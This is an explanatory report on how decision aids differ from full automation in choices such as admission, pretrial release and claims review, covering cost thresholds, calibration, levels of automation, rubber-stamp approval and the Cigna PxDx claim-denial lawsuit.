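# Decision aids for choices among fixed options, and how they differ from full automation

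## Choosing among fixed options with limited means and partial knowledge

Doctors, judges, caseworkers and loan officers often have to pick one action from a short list without knowing all the facts that would settle which is best. Laws and policies forbid some actions in some cases, and beds, staff and money run short. Software now plays a part in many of these decisions. A decision aid gives information about the options, narrows them or recommends one, while a person keeps real power to choose. Under full automation, the system's output becomes the decision without a person choosing in that case. Both are ways of making the same decision, so a comparison has to start with the parts of that decision.

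Three real decisions are of this kind. *Alignment with New York City's Pretrial Release Assessment* (Goh, Rempel and Weill, 2025) studied judges who receive a tool's recommendation and then almost always choose between release on a promise to return to court, supervised release, bail and detention. The *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* gives child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a risk score before they decide whether to open a formal investigation, provide services or referrals, or offer lighter support. A radiologist reading a screening mammogram decides whether to call the woman back for more tests or return her to routine screening. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* tested software as the second reader on past cases from two English centres.

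### The parts of the decision

The actions on the list are the options, and the decision-maker is the person with authority to choose one of them in a given case. The options here exclude each other. For example, a judge cannot both release and detain the same defendant. Many planning problems lack this feature. Bana e Costa (1996), in *Les problématiques de l'aide à la décision*, describes a study of where to place ten business-support centres among 26 regions of Portugal. Choosing one region did not rule out the others but could change how useful they were, so nobody could judge the regions one at a time.

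Rules then shorten the list. The National Center for State Courts' *Pretrial Release* sets out the American Bar Association's four pretrial options, which run from release on the defendant's own recognizance to detention without bail, but a judge cannot use all four in every case. Fresno County, California's guide to pretrial assessment explains that the US Constitution makes release the norm and detention a limited exception, and that state laws usually restrict detention further. According to Allegheny County's *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2024), staff must investigate every report that falls into the legal category of child protective services, but they may investigate or screen out reports in the "general" category, which covers matters such as neglect, truancy and parents' substance use. The permitted options are those that remain after rules and available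 resources have removed the rest.

Unlike a rule, a shortage can be temporary and depends on other people's cases. A full ward rules out admission only until a bed comes free, and giving that bed to one patient denies it to another, whereas the law on detention applies regardless of who else is in court that day. Time is also scarce. Tsoukiàs, in *From decision theory to decision aiding methodology*, recounts how the economist Herbert Simon observed decisions inside real organisations in the 1940s and concluded that people never have a very precise idea of their problem and always work within limits of time and resources. In Simon's account, they take the first solution that seems satisfactory rather than look for the best one. With only three or four options, a person can compare them all, so a lack of time mainly limits how much they can find out about the facts.

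The fact that matters most to a decision is usually one that nobody can observe when choosing, such as whether the patient is ill, whether the defendant would come back to court, or whether the child will come to harm. Decision theorists call this fact the state of the world. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (Hullman, Wu and colleagues, 2025) defines a decision problem by an unknown state, a set of actions, and a loss function, which assigns a number to how bad each action would be in each possible state. A rational decision-maker uses the available information to assign a probability to each state, calculates each action's average loss under those probabilities, and takes the action with the lowest average. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) uses the same set-up for a physician who combines training, experience and what the consultation revealed with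 a signal from an AI system.

Estimating the state is useful only if the loss depends on it. If admission were the best option for both ill and healthy patients, the doctor could admit everyone without estimating who is ill.

### Choosing, sorting and ranking

"Deciding" covers several different jobs. Bernard Roy, a French operations researcher, first separated three of them in 1973, according to Bana e Costa. Roy (1996), in *Problematics as Guides in Decision Aiding*, defines them by what the help should produce:

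- Choosing narrows the actions to a subset as small as possible, so that the decision-maker can eventually take one. The subset may hold the best actions or merely satisfactory ones.
- Sorting assigns each action to a category, and norms define the categories beforehand.
- Ranking puts the actions, or the most attractive of them, in order of preference. The order may be partial, with some actions left uncompared.

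Roy adds description as a fourth type, in which the help consists of setting out the actions and their consequences in suitable terms.

The same set of options can be used for choosing, ranking or sorting. Tsoukiàs illustrates this with a group of candidates in *Aiding to Decide. Concepts and Issues*. An employer may want to recruit one person or list the candidates from best to worst, while a school may want to sort them into those it will accept immediately, reject immediately or interview. Choosing and ranking require comparing candidates with each other, whereas sorting requires comparing each candidate with an outside standard. Bana e Costa encountered this difference while advising on a computing post. The employer refused to take a bad candidate, even if that meant rejecting everyone who had applied. A ranking could not have met that demand because it always puts someone first, even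 if every candidate is bad.

The professionals in this report may be choosing, sorting or ranking, depending on what they are looking at. A doctor with one patient chooses among options. A hospital looking at a whole day's arrivals sorts patients into groups, and needs to rank them if it has two beds left. The same risk score can be used for all three tasks, but ranking only requires the scores to be in the right order, while sorting patients against a fixed cut-off requires the scores themselves to be right.

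Tsoukiàs represents a decision problem as a triple ⟨A, V, Π⟩, which he calls a problem formulation. A is the set of potential actions. V is the set of points of view from which to assess them, which can include measurable attributes, stakeholders' opinions and future scenarios. Π is the problem statement, which specifies what the person wants to do with the set, such as choose from it, rank it or sort it. In an emergency department, A might be three ways of handling a patient. V might be the harm from untreated illness and the burden of a hospital stay, each assessed under the scenarios "ill" and "healthy". Π might be to choose one action.

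V should include only the attributes that matter to the decision. To test whether an attribute does, Colorni and Tsoukiàs (2023), in *What is a decision problem?*, ask whether the person would decide differently between two alternatives that were identical except for that attribute. In their example, staff sending patients to hospital departments may know a patient's age, height and address, but most of the time only the symptoms bear on where the patient should go.

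### When the options have to be invented

All of this assumes that the set A is given, but often it is not. Colorni and Tsoukiàs argue that most clients start with only a vague idea of their options, and that building the set is itself a decision problem. In their account, an analyst divides up the current set with the available tools. If the client dislikes every result, the two of them look for new attributes or variables to enlarge the set, an activity Colorni and Tsoukiàs call creative. The work alternates between these two activities until the client is satisfied. Even when the components of the options are known, the set can be huge. In one of their examples, a client wants to cover a city of 20 districts with as few facilities as possible. Each district either gets a facility or does not, so there are 2 to the power of 20, or just over a million, possible plans.

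A judge at a bail hearing only has to compare a handful of named options, which the legislature set long ago. Such decisions suit software because a developer can list the options, attach past outcomes to cases and test the results. But a fixed list can leave out the best option. Bana e Costa warns that decision aiding fails when the set of actions is always treated as stable, since new information during a study can suggest new actions. If the best thing for a patient were a nurse's visit the next morning, and that was not on the list, even accurate predictions would not reveal it.

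### An example: home, observe or admit

A patient arrives with symptoms that might mean a serious illness. The doctor can send the patient home, keep the patient under observation for some hours, or admit the patient to a ward. The probability that the patient has the illness is *p*. The losses below are invented and use an arbitrary scale on which sending home a patient who has the illness counts as 100.

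| Option | Cost if ill | Cost if healthy | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send home | 100 | 0 | 100*p* |
| Observe | 20 | 3 | 3 + 17*p* |
| Admit | 0 | 10 | 10 − 10*p* |

The expected cost in the last column is the cost if ill times *p*, plus the cost if healthy times (1 − *p*). For observation, this is 20*p* + 3(1 − *p*), or 3 + 17*p*. Observation has a cost even for an ill patient because treatment starts late.

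To minimize expected cost, the doctor should send the patient home when *p* is below about 3.6%, observe from there up to about 25.9%, and admit above that. The first threshold is where sending the patient home and observation have equal expected costs, 100*p* = 3 + 17*p*. The second is where observation and admission do, 3 + 17*p* = 10 − 10*p*.

When the probability of illness is 2%, the expected losses are 2 for sending the patient home, 3.34 for observation and 9.8 for admission, so home is the best choice. At 10%, they are 10, 4.7 and 9. Sending the patient home is then the worst choice, even though the patient is nine times as likely to be healthy as ill. At 40%, they are 40, 9.8 and 6, so the doctor should admit the patient despite the patient probably being healthy.

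Pauker and Kassirer worked out this structure for medicine in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), where a physician can withhold treatment, order a test or treat at once. They derived two thresholds for the probability of disease, a "testing" threshold and a "test-treatment" threshold, from the reliability and risks of the test and the benefits and risks of the treatment. If the probability is below both, the physician withholds treatment; if it is above both, the physician treats without testing; if it is between them, the test is worth its risks. In the example here, observation corresponds to the test.

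The thresholds are only as good as the costs used to calculate them. If sending home an ill patient counted as 200 instead of 100, the limit for sending patients home would drop from 3.6% to about 1.6%, while the limit for admission would stay the same. This change would come from the costs and not from the patients, so it matters who sets the costs. Full wards or a legal rule can also remove an option, which changes the doctor's thresholds.

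### Probabilities, false alarms and misses

The example assumed that the doctor had a value for *p*. That value may come from clinical judgement or from a model, a formula that a computer has fitted to the records of past patients. Either way, an estimate of 10% means that about one in ten of all patients who look like this one on the available information is ill. It doesn't tell the doctor whether this particular patient is ill.

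A threshold turns such an estimate into an action. *Rational decision making in medicine* describes it as the link between evidence, which comes in degrees, and a yes-or-no decision. Using a threshold allows two kinds of error. A false alarm, or false positive, is a case above the threshold in which the feared condition is absent, such as a healthy patient whom the doctor admits. A miss, or false negative, is a case below the threshold in which the condition is present, such as an ill patient whom the doctor sends home. Lowering the threshold reduces misses but adds false alarms, and raising it does the reverse, so reducing both at once requires better information.

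The right threshold depends on how harmful each of the two errors is. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant, to help surgeons choose between advanced and conservative surgery. Experts often recommend a threshold of 10%. This means accepting up to nine advanced operations on women with benign tumours for each one on a woman with a malignant tumour, which amounts to treating the benefit of a needed operation as nine times the harm of an unneeded one. Clinicians from different countries chose thresholds ranging from 5%, which accepts up to 19 unneeded operations for each needed one, to 40%, which accepts up to three unneeded operations for every two needed ones.

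The same arithmetic applies to the patient example. Observing a healthy patient costs 3 more than sending that patient home, and observing an ill one saves 80. The threshold is therefore 3 / (3 + 80), or 3.6%, at which the doctor is willing to observe about 27 healthy patients for each ill one.

Limited means can also determine a threshold. *Predicting HIV viral non-suppression in Uganda* set two thresholds for a model that estimates the risk that treatment is failing to suppress a patient's virus. The "screening-first" threshold had to catch at least 95% of such patients in the training data, because missing one has serious consequences. The "capacity-first" threshold was set at the 95th percentile of risk, so it flagged roughly the 5% of patients at highest risk.

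Because people set the threshold, some results that seem to come from the software actually come from how it is used. The review *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* pooled six studies and found no consistent effect of AI on how many women radiologists called back. The rate fell by a fifth in a Danish programme and rose by 13% in a Spanish one. The review attributes the difference to where each programme set its threshold and how it settled disagreements between readings, rather than to the algorithm. In the English second-reader study, the developer used 10,000 cases from each centre to pick a threshold that suited the local recall rate.

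### Calibration, and judging a decision afterwards

A threshold of 3.6% is useful only if estimates near 3.6% are calibrated. An estimator is calibrated when events happen about as often as it predicts, so that events given a probability of 70% happen about 70% of the time. Calibration differs from discrimination, which is the ability to give higher probabilities to people who have the condition than to people who do not. Van Calster and colleagues point out that dividing every probability from the ovarian tumour model by 100 would not change its discrimination, because the women would stay in the same order. But even women at extremely high risk would then fall below the threshold and be advised against advanced surgery.

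Real models make errors of this kind, though usually smaller ones. *Structured MOAKS-based MRI features for predicting medial joint space narrowing progression* reports on models that use scans to predict whether a knee joint will deteriorate. One predicted an average risk of 43.2% for a test group in which 9.3% had the outcome. A standard correction, fitted on separate data, lowered the average to about 11%, though nobody has yet checked the corrected figures on patients from elsewhere. In the patient example, a doctor who follows the thresholds and reads the uncorrected 43.2% will admit. If the true risk is 9.3%, admission has an expected cost of about 9.1 and observation about 4.6, so the doctor has chosen an option with twice the expected cost of the best one.

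Some decisions turn out badly even when risk estimates are perfectly calibrated. A doctor should send home a patient whose true risk is 2%, but one in fifty such patients will be ill. For this reason, Hullman and colleagues object to scoring decisions by whether they proved correct in hindsight. In their example, a doctor sees a photograph of a skin condition whose features most often mean melanoma, but the patient turns out to have psoriasis. The doctor was right, given the evidence, to think melanoma most likely. Hindsight scoring also counts all errors alike, yet a doctor may do well to follow up a possible melanoma even when psoriasis is likelier, because delay is so dangerous if the patient has melanoma.

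In breast screening, it can be hard to say whether a reader missed a cancer. An interval cancer is one found between a negative screening examination and the next appointment. In *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, radiologists reviewed the earlier images of 46 such cancers. They judged 8 (17%) to be false negatives and 19 (41%) to be true negatives, with no sign of cancer that a reader should have caught. The other 19 showed minimal signs, which the reviewers considered significant in 10 cases and non-specific in 9. The sample is small, and the reviewers, unlike the original readers, knew that a cancer had followed.

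## What separates a decision aid from full automation

A doctor and software can share the work of admitting patients in many ways that fall between the doctor working without software and the software admitting patients by itself. Engineers first classified these arrangements by how much the computer does, and later also by which parts of the work it does. These classifications describe a system's design, but whether the person using it can really choose also depends on their time, information and skill, and on what happens to people who disagree with the software.

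### Ten levels of automation

Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, studied how people remotely control underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms. They described ways for an operator and a computer to share a decision, from the operator doing everything to the computer doing everything. The ten levels that people usually quote are a shorter version from Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (2000).

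| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help |
| 2 | Offers the complete set of options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one option |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | Carries out its choice unless the person vetoes it within a limited time |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only on request |
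| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if its program calls for it |
| 10 | Decides and acts alone, whatever the person wants |

Levels 2 to 4 are decision aids because nothing happens until a person picks an option. At levels 7 to 10, the computer acts without waiting for anyone, which is full automation. Levels 5 and 6 are harder to place. Level 5 covers both a doctor who studies a recommendation before approving it and one who clicks "approve" without reading it, and at level 6, doing nothing counts as agreement.

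The short list leaves out much of Sheridan and Verplank's original table. *Beyond Cooperative Robotics* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2011) points out that the table ran to three pages and had separate columns for what the person does and what the computer does, such as requesting options, selecting one, approving it and starting the action. The table's title also limited it to "a single elemental decisive step". Researchers later applied the levels to whole jobs, where they mean much less. The paper also observes that almost any machine counts as fully autonomous if its task is small enough. A level therefore means little unless it is tied to a particular step. For example, a program that calculates a patient's probability of illness does the calculation alone, but the doctor may still have complete control over where the patient goes.

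### Functions and roles

Parasuraman and colleagues addressed part of this problem by dividing the work into four functions: gathering information, analysing it, selecting an action and carrying it out. Each function can be automated to a different level. Suppose a hospital buys software for deciding whether to send a patient home, observe them or admit them.

| Function | What happens | Approximate level |
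|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | The software collects test results and old records, and lists them if the doctor asks | 8 |
| Analysing it | The software calculates the probability of illness and always displays it | 7 |
| Selecting an action | The software recommends one of the three options, and the doctor chooses | 4 |
| Carrying it out | Staff arrange the bed or the discharge themselves | 1 |

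The numbers are approximate because the ten descriptions fit choosing better than they fit collecting data. Still, they show why calling the whole system "level 4" would be misleading.

A doctor with full control over the selection can still choose wrongly if the software makes an error in an earlier function that it performs alone. Suppose the patient's probability of illness is 10% on all the available evidence, but the software fails to collect one blood test and displays 2%. With the costs used earlier, sending the patient home is the best option at 2% but the worst at 10%.

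Decision-making can also be divided by role. Bellenguez, Brauner and Tsoukiàs (2024), in *From decision aiding to the massive use of algorithms*, describe three roles taken from earlier research. The moderator keeps the process moving, the generator analyses the data and builds feasible solutions, and the decider makes the final choice among them. A person, a machine or a mixture of the two can fill each role. When the options are fixed, the generator mainly removes those that are not permitted and evaluates the rest.

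The moderator's role, noticing that a case needs a decision, is easy to overlook because it comes before any visible choice. If the hospital's software alerts a doctor only when the probability of illness exceeds 3.6%, the doctor may have complete freedom over every patient in an alert, but the alert rule has made the decision for the other patients, who go home without a doctor considering them. *Liable, but Not in Control?* (Wagner, 2019) gives an example from Facebook, where human reviewers check posts that users complain about. According to reports that Wagner calls anecdotal, the software passed a post to reviewers only after dozens of users had complained about it, except in very urgent cases such as self-harm.

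### Quasi-automation and tests of a real choice

A system at level 5 on paper can work like one at level 10 when the person who formally approves each decision has no practical ability to change it. Wagner calls this quasi-automation, meaning that people merely rubber-stamp the decisions of an otherwise fully automated system.

A person's presence is weak evidence that a person made the choice. In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) define a human in the loop as an individual involved in a single, particular algorithmic decision. Someone can be involved without having any influence. They also warn of the "MABA-MABA trap", named after old lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Policymakers fall into it when they respond to an algorithm's weaknesses by simply adding a person, although combining people and machines creates new problems.

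Whether a person has a real choice plausibly depends on whether they have formal authority, relevant information, enough time, competence, and the freedom to depart from the recommendation without penalty.

Formal authority means that the organisation's rules allow the person to choose another option. It is necessary and easy to check from documents, but practice may differ. Wagner describes border police who receive the names of passengers whom software flags as likely criminals. The officers can in theory ignore a name, but he argues that in practice they follow every lead, partly because police forces use the results of the searches to calibrate the software. His evidence for this comes partly from conversations with people who know the system, so it does not establish how often officers ignore a name.

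A decision-maker also needs information that could reveal a mistake. A doctor who sees only the words "10%, observe" has nothing to check. But access to information does not guarantee a real choice, since the doctor may have no time to open the record or may not realise that the software has left something out of it. The doctor's private information, meaning what the doctor knows about the case that is not in the system's data, is especially important. For example, the doctor may have seen that the patient could barely stand. A doctor with no such knowledge and no way to examine the recommendation can disagree with it but has no grounds to.

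As for time, Wagner cites an estimate that border guards in the European Union have an average of 12 seconds to decide whether a traveller is legitimate. Studies he reviews found that drivers of partly self-driving cars needed about 10 seconds to regain basic control and 30 to 40 seconds to regain adequate control. If a car hands over control five seconds before a crash, the driver has authority over the car but cannot use it. The time test can also overstate a person's control, because people do not always use the time they have, as when a doctor with an hour to spare accepts a recommendation in one second.

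Competence usually means training and experience in the task, which may not be enough to catch the software's mistakes. According to Wagner, drivers find it hard to predict when a self-driving system will fail because it typically errs by misidentifying objects its sensors detect, whereas human drivers typically err by losing attention. Competence can also decline after an organisation has checked it. Bellenguez and colleagues argue that experienced decision-makers who work through a tool gradually lose the ability to analyse a decision in detail on their own, but they do not measure this effect.

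The last condition concerns the burden of an override, which is a decision that departs from the aid's recommendation. Few organisations would openly punish overrides, but a doctor who makes one may have to fill in a long form, wait for a superior or miss a target for patients seen per hour. Asking for a one-sentence reason is different, since it takes little effort and lets others learn from the case. Even without such burdens, doctors may fear that colleagues will blame them more for a bad outcome after an override than after following the software. An organisation could formally satisfy the test without removing that fear.

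Wagner proposes seven criteria for recognising quasi-automation. They include time, qualification, information and the authority to change the decision, which European data-protection authorities had also emphasised in 2017. The other three are how much support people receive for demanding work, how far they have to adapt to the system and how much liability they bear. He considers heavy liability a warning sign because an organisation may be keeping a person in the process mainly to take the blame.

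All five conditions have to hold in the same case. A hospital that gives its doctors two seconds per decision cannot make up for it by hiring excellent doctors. A more direct way to assess a particular decision is to ask whether the person could have discovered a good reason to choose differently, and whether the organisation would then have carried out that choice. If either answer is no, the person's approval did not affect the result.

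### Four hard cases

**Approval by default.** Suppose the software recommends sending a patient home and starts the discharge after ten minutes unless a doctor objects. If the doctor is looking at that patient's file, this differs little from asking for approval. But if the doctor is treating someone else, the recommendation takes effect without anyone choosing it. The same software may therefore aid one decision and automate the next. Hospitals can reduce the harm by setting a safer default for when nobody responds, though this doesn't give the doctor any more of a choice. For a patient with a 10% probability of illness, defaulting to observation has less than half the expected loss of defaulting to discharge.

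A binding cut-off can turn a score into full automation, even though the software only calculates a number, which looks like analysis. If hospital policy requires staff to admit every patient whose score exceeds 25.9%, the score and the policy together determine the result above that line, and the doctor who signs the admission form has not chosen anything. This is full automation even if a person types in the data and fills in the form. Below the line, the doctor may still choose between home and observation, so the same score is an aid there. If the score depends on the doctor's judgement, such as how severe the patient's pain is, the doctor can still influence the result above the line through that input. However, a policy that works only when doctors adjust their answers is a poor way to give them discretion.

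Johnson and colleagues question whether narrowing the options to a few leaves more to the person than suggesting one, as the ten levels imply. They ask who holds the power if the computer filters the options and the person cannot find out what the others were. For a patient with a 40% probability of illness, software at level 3 might show only "home" and "observe". The doctor would then choose observation, although admission has a lower expected cost. Software at level 4 might make the worse mistake of recommending home, which has the highest expected cost, but show all three options. A doctor who notices the mistake can still admit the patient. Most doctors would notice if one of three familiar options was missing, but the danger is greater when the rules are complicated and staff rely on the software to tell them which options are permitted.

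Interfaces can restrict a choice more mildly. Bellenguez and colleagues argue that pre-set parameters and formatted screens can discourage decision-makers from making exceptions even when they want to. For example, a doctor may know of a fourth course of action but be unable to select it because the screen lists only three.

Under **deferral**, the system decides some cases itself and passes the rest to a person. It might send home every patient with a risk below 1% and leave all others to the doctor. For the first group, this is full automation, while the second may get a genuine human decision, with or without an aid. An average over both groups would be misleading. If a hospital reports that doctors decide 60% of its cases, a patient in the other 40% can't tell from that figure who decided theirs. The people who set the 1% limit controlled the rule but did not decide that patient's case.

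Wagner makes a similar distinction about the border police. Some officers can change the software, for example by adding a variable for tickets paid for in cash and checking whether it leads to more arrests. This gives them influence over future lists but does not help the officer who has to decide whether to search the person in front of them.

### Batch approval and the Cigna denials

A person who approves many decisions at once may have examined all of them or none. The best-known dispute over this practice concerns the US health insurer Cigna and its PxDx claims process. In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that Cigna's doctors had used PxDx to deny over 300,000 requests for payment in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. ProPublica cited corporate documents for these numbers, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Cigna asks court to toss lawsuit accusing it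 of improperly rejecting claims*.

At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 denials would take 100 hours of doctors' time. Axios' *AI lawsuits spread to health* (2023) also reports an allegation that one medical director rejected 60,000 claims in a month, which would take 20 hours at the same speed. According to Axios, ProPublica and the law firm behind a lawsuit against Cigna both concluded that such speeds were possible only if people confirmed the algorithm's decisions in bulk.

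The figure is an average, so doctors may not have spent 1.2 seconds on any particular claim. Spending two minutes on one claim in every hundred and no time on the other 99 would produce the same average. But however doctors divided their time, they could not have read most of the files. If the figure is right, the process fails the time test for nearly every claim, even though doctors are competent to judge medical need and had formal authority over the denials.

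Cigna rejects this account. In its request to dismiss the lawsuit, it called ProPublica's article "misleading and inflammatory" and said that the lawsuits were based on a misunderstanding of how PxDx works and when Cigna uses it. It also told InsuranceNewsNet that PxDx does not deny anyone care, because the review happens only after treatment. In its answer to the complaint, Cigna (2025) denied both that PxDx is an "algorithm" and that its decisions on the plaintiffs' claims broke the federal law on employee benefit plans.

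The point about treatment affects the size of the harm, because a patient who has already had a test faces a bill and not a missed diagnosis, but it does not change who decided to refuse payment. Whether PxDx counts as an "algorithm" also matters little, since even a simple table of rules can automate a decision if its output takes effect without anyone choosing. A better defence of batch denial would be that some claims require no judgement. If a health plan plainly excludes a procedure, refusal is the only permitted option, however long a doctor studies the file. But then the doctor's signature adds nothing, and the insurer should not present the refusal as a doctor's assessment.

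On March 31, 2025, Judge Dale Drozd, of the federal court for the Eastern District of California, allowed part of the lawsuit against Cigna to continue. Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025) reports that the ruling relied on Cigna's own requirement that a human doctor evaluate the need for care, and that the surviving claims were for unfair competition and breach of fiduciary duty, the duty to act in the interests of plan members. The judge dismissed the claims that Cigna had wrongly denied benefits, but Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court’s Go-Ahead* (2025) notes that he allowed the plaintiffs to amend them. He also dismissed the other claims of three of the six named plaintiffs.

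A fourth plaintiff left the case in August 2026, leaving two plaintiffs (*Joint Stipulation*, 2026). Later that month, both sides asked for slightly more time to question a remaining Cigna witness. Their *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) records that Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents and that earlier court orders set the trial for November 30, 2027. It proposed an October 29, 2026 deadline for the plaintiffs' request to represent a wider class of patients and a March 2027 deadline for the last brief on that request. In August 2026, the parties were still gathering evidence, and the court had not decided whether doctors really reviewed the claims.

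Outsiders usually find it hard to establish how much of a decision was automated. Bloomberg Government's *AI, Algorithm-Based Health Insurer Denials Pose New Legal Threat* reports that some insurers deny that an algorithm handled the plaintiffs' claims, and that proving otherwise can be difficult. A patient sees only a refusal, which looks the same whether a doctor spent ten minutes on the claim or signed it along with thousands of others.

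### What a low override rate proves

The override rate is a convenient measure for people who can't see what happens inside an organisation, because it requires only a comparison of recommendations with final decisions. Wagner uses it in his last criterion, arguing that a person who regularly agrees with the machine and only very rarely disagrees is highly likely to have too little agency.

People would also rarely override a very good aid, so the override rate alone doesn't show how well they catch its errors. Suppose software recommends the wrong option for 20 of 1,000 patients, judged on everything the doctor knows. A careful doctor who overrides only those 20 recommendations has an override rate of 2%. A careless doctor who overrides 20 at random has the same rate but catches an average of only 0.4 errors. At another hospital, where the software is wrong for 200 of 1,000 patients, a doctor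 who overrides 20 of those errors also has a rate of 2% but misses the other 180.

An aid's override rate, the share of cases in which the decision-maker departs from its recommendation, has to be compared with how often there was good reason to depart from it. If an aid is known to be wrong in a fifth of cases, a 2% override rate is strong evidence that something is preventing people from correcting it. If the aid's error rate is unknown, the same override rate is a reason to investigate. The number of cases also matters. With an aid that is wrong 2% of the time, even a doctor who catches every error has about a 36% chance of making no overrides in 50 cases. Over 300 cases, that chance falls to about 0.2%, so the absence of any overrides would be hard to explain by the quality of the aid.

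A high override rate does not prove that people have a real choice. They may override an aid because it is bad or because they distrust it without reason, and a superior may reverse their overrides before they take effect.

A hospital can learn more by giving doctors a set of past cases in which some of the recommendations are deliberately wrong. Using past cases avoids risk to patients, but doctors must have the same information and time as in their normal work, and they should not know which cases are wrong. If they catch most of the planted errors, a low override rate in daily practice probably means the aid is good. If they approve nearly all of the errors, their approval offers little protection when the software makes a real mistake.

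## Why no algorithm is always right, and what follows from that

A test with planted errors is useful because real recommendations are sometimes wrong. Some errors come from a weak model, whose developer may have had too few past cases, left out useful measurements or chosen a formula that misses a pattern in the data. A better model would reduce these errors. Others would remain even if the software made the best possible use of every record it receives.

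### Where the remaining errors come from

The data may not determine the outcome. If patients with the same record have a 10% risk of illness, the record is not enough to identify which of them are ill. The psychologist Gordon Allport objected in 1942 to treating such figures as an individual's chances. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) quotes his example that even if 80% of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, a particular one is certain either to reoffend or to go straight, and someone who knew all the causes could predict which. The epidemiologist Bradford Hill answered this kind of objection in 1952 by arguing that if patients are too different from one another for a statistician to count, doctors cannot learn from their past patients either. Both points can be right, since the 10% describes a group of patients who cannot be told apart by their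 records. A new test might help distinguish them, but a better model of the same record will not.

Decision-makers often know some of what the record leaves out. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of what doctors learn by talking to patients. No model can use a fact that nobody has recorded, but staff can start recording it. Recht points out that language models can now process detailed health records, so software can use a growing range of facts.

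An algorithm can also accurately predict the wrong outcome. Courts want to know whether a defendant would commit a crime, but developers often train models on arrests. Coston, Kawakami and colleagues note in *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (2022) that arrests show racial disparities even for crimes that different groups commit at similar rates, so a model that predicts arrests well may still predict crime badly. De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues describe a similar problem with using healthcare costs to measure need in *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021). The US healthcare system often spends considerably less on Black patients than on white patients with similar needs, so a model that predicts costs may rank healthier white patients ahead of sicker Black ones.

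Improving such a model only makes it better at predicting the substitute. The developer has to change the target, which is difficult when no single recorded outcome captures what matters. Child-welfare models that predict whether a child will enter foster care can miss at-risk children whom other services could protect. The foster-care target has some basis, since Coston and colleagues cite evidence that the Allegheny tool's score also identifies children more likely to need hospital treatment for an injury later. De-Arteaga and colleagues propose training models on experts' past decisions where the experts seem to agree, and on recorded outcomes elsewhere. In their tests on calls to a child-abuse hotline, this improved precision for high-risk cases that the foster-care target did not fully capture. But the method assumes that experts are right when they agree, and they may share a bias.

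Another gap is that records usually show what followed the chosen option, but little about what would have followed the others. A court never learns whether a defendant it detained would have returned to court. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. Statistical corrections exist, but De-Arteaga and colleagues explain that they typically work only if every kind of case had some chance of receiving the decision that reveals the outcome. If doctors have always admitted patients who cannot stand, no model can learn from the hospital's records what happens to such patients at home. The decision can also change the outcome. If a social worker's visit makes a child safer, the data will understate the family's risk before the visit.

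Finally, the world changes after the developer has collected the data. Recht notes that technology companies constantly retrain their models for this reason, while medical risk scores may stay the same for decades even though they become ineffective within years. *Promises and pitfalls of artificial intelligence for legal applications* (2024) says that the mismatch between a model's training data and the people it is later used on is an open research problem. It adds that courts mostly use tools developed elsewhere and not tailored to the local population. Retraining helps only once enough new cases have accumulated. A person may notice a change sooner, although Recht observes that neither people nor statistics can handle new cases that are completely unlike past ones.

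### One hundred patients with the same record

Suppose 100 patients with identical records arrive at the hospital from the earlier example, and 10 of them are ill. At that risk, the best that software can do with these records is recommend observation for everyone, at a cost of 4.7 per patient.

The doctor also sees the patients walk in. Twenty of them can barely stand, and 8 of those are ill. Of the other 80, 2 are ill. Admitting the 20 brings a loss of 10 for each of the 12 healthy patients among them. Sending the 80 home brings a loss of 100 for each of the 2 ill patients among them. The total loss is 320, or 3.2 per patient, about a third less than the loss from observing everyone.

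A count of correct diagnoses would not show this benefit. Most of the 20 unsteady patients are healthy, so the most accurate yes-or-no prediction is still "healthy" for all 100, which is wrong for 10. If the doctor predicted illness for all 20, he or she would make 14 errors (12 false alarms and 2 misses). The doctor would then be 86% accurate and the software 90%, although the doctor knows something that makes the decisions much better.

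The doctor also makes mistakes, sending two ill patients home and giving beds to 12 healthy ones. Someone who knew who was ill could reduce the cost to zero, so the remaining 3.2 comes from a lack of facts available to either the doctor or the software.

The doctor's impression also has to be related to illness. Suppose another doctor feels just as sure about 20 of the patients, but that feeling is unrelated to whether they are ill. On average, 2 of those 20 will be ill, and so will 8 of the other 80. Admitting the 20 and sending the 80 home costs 980, or 9.8 per patient, which is more than twice the cost of observing everyone.

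### From "the algorithm errs" to "a person must decide"

People often argue that a person must make a decision because the algorithm is sometimes wrong. Written out in full, the argument needs two more premises:

1. The algorithm sometimes chooses the wrong option.
2. A person deciding the same cases would make fewer errors, or less harmful ones.
3. Whoever would make fewer or less harmful errors should decide.
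4. Therefore, a person should decide.

Premise 1 is true of any algorithm that has to choose without knowing all the facts. It is equally true of people, so it gives no reason to prefer either. The argument therefore depends mainly on premise 2, which only evidence can support. The first doctor in the example satisfies it and the second does not, although both might say with the same confidence that a patient "looks ill". A weaker version of the premise, that a person can recognise at least some of the algorithm's errors, would support letting the person override the algorithm, but not having the person decide every case unaided.

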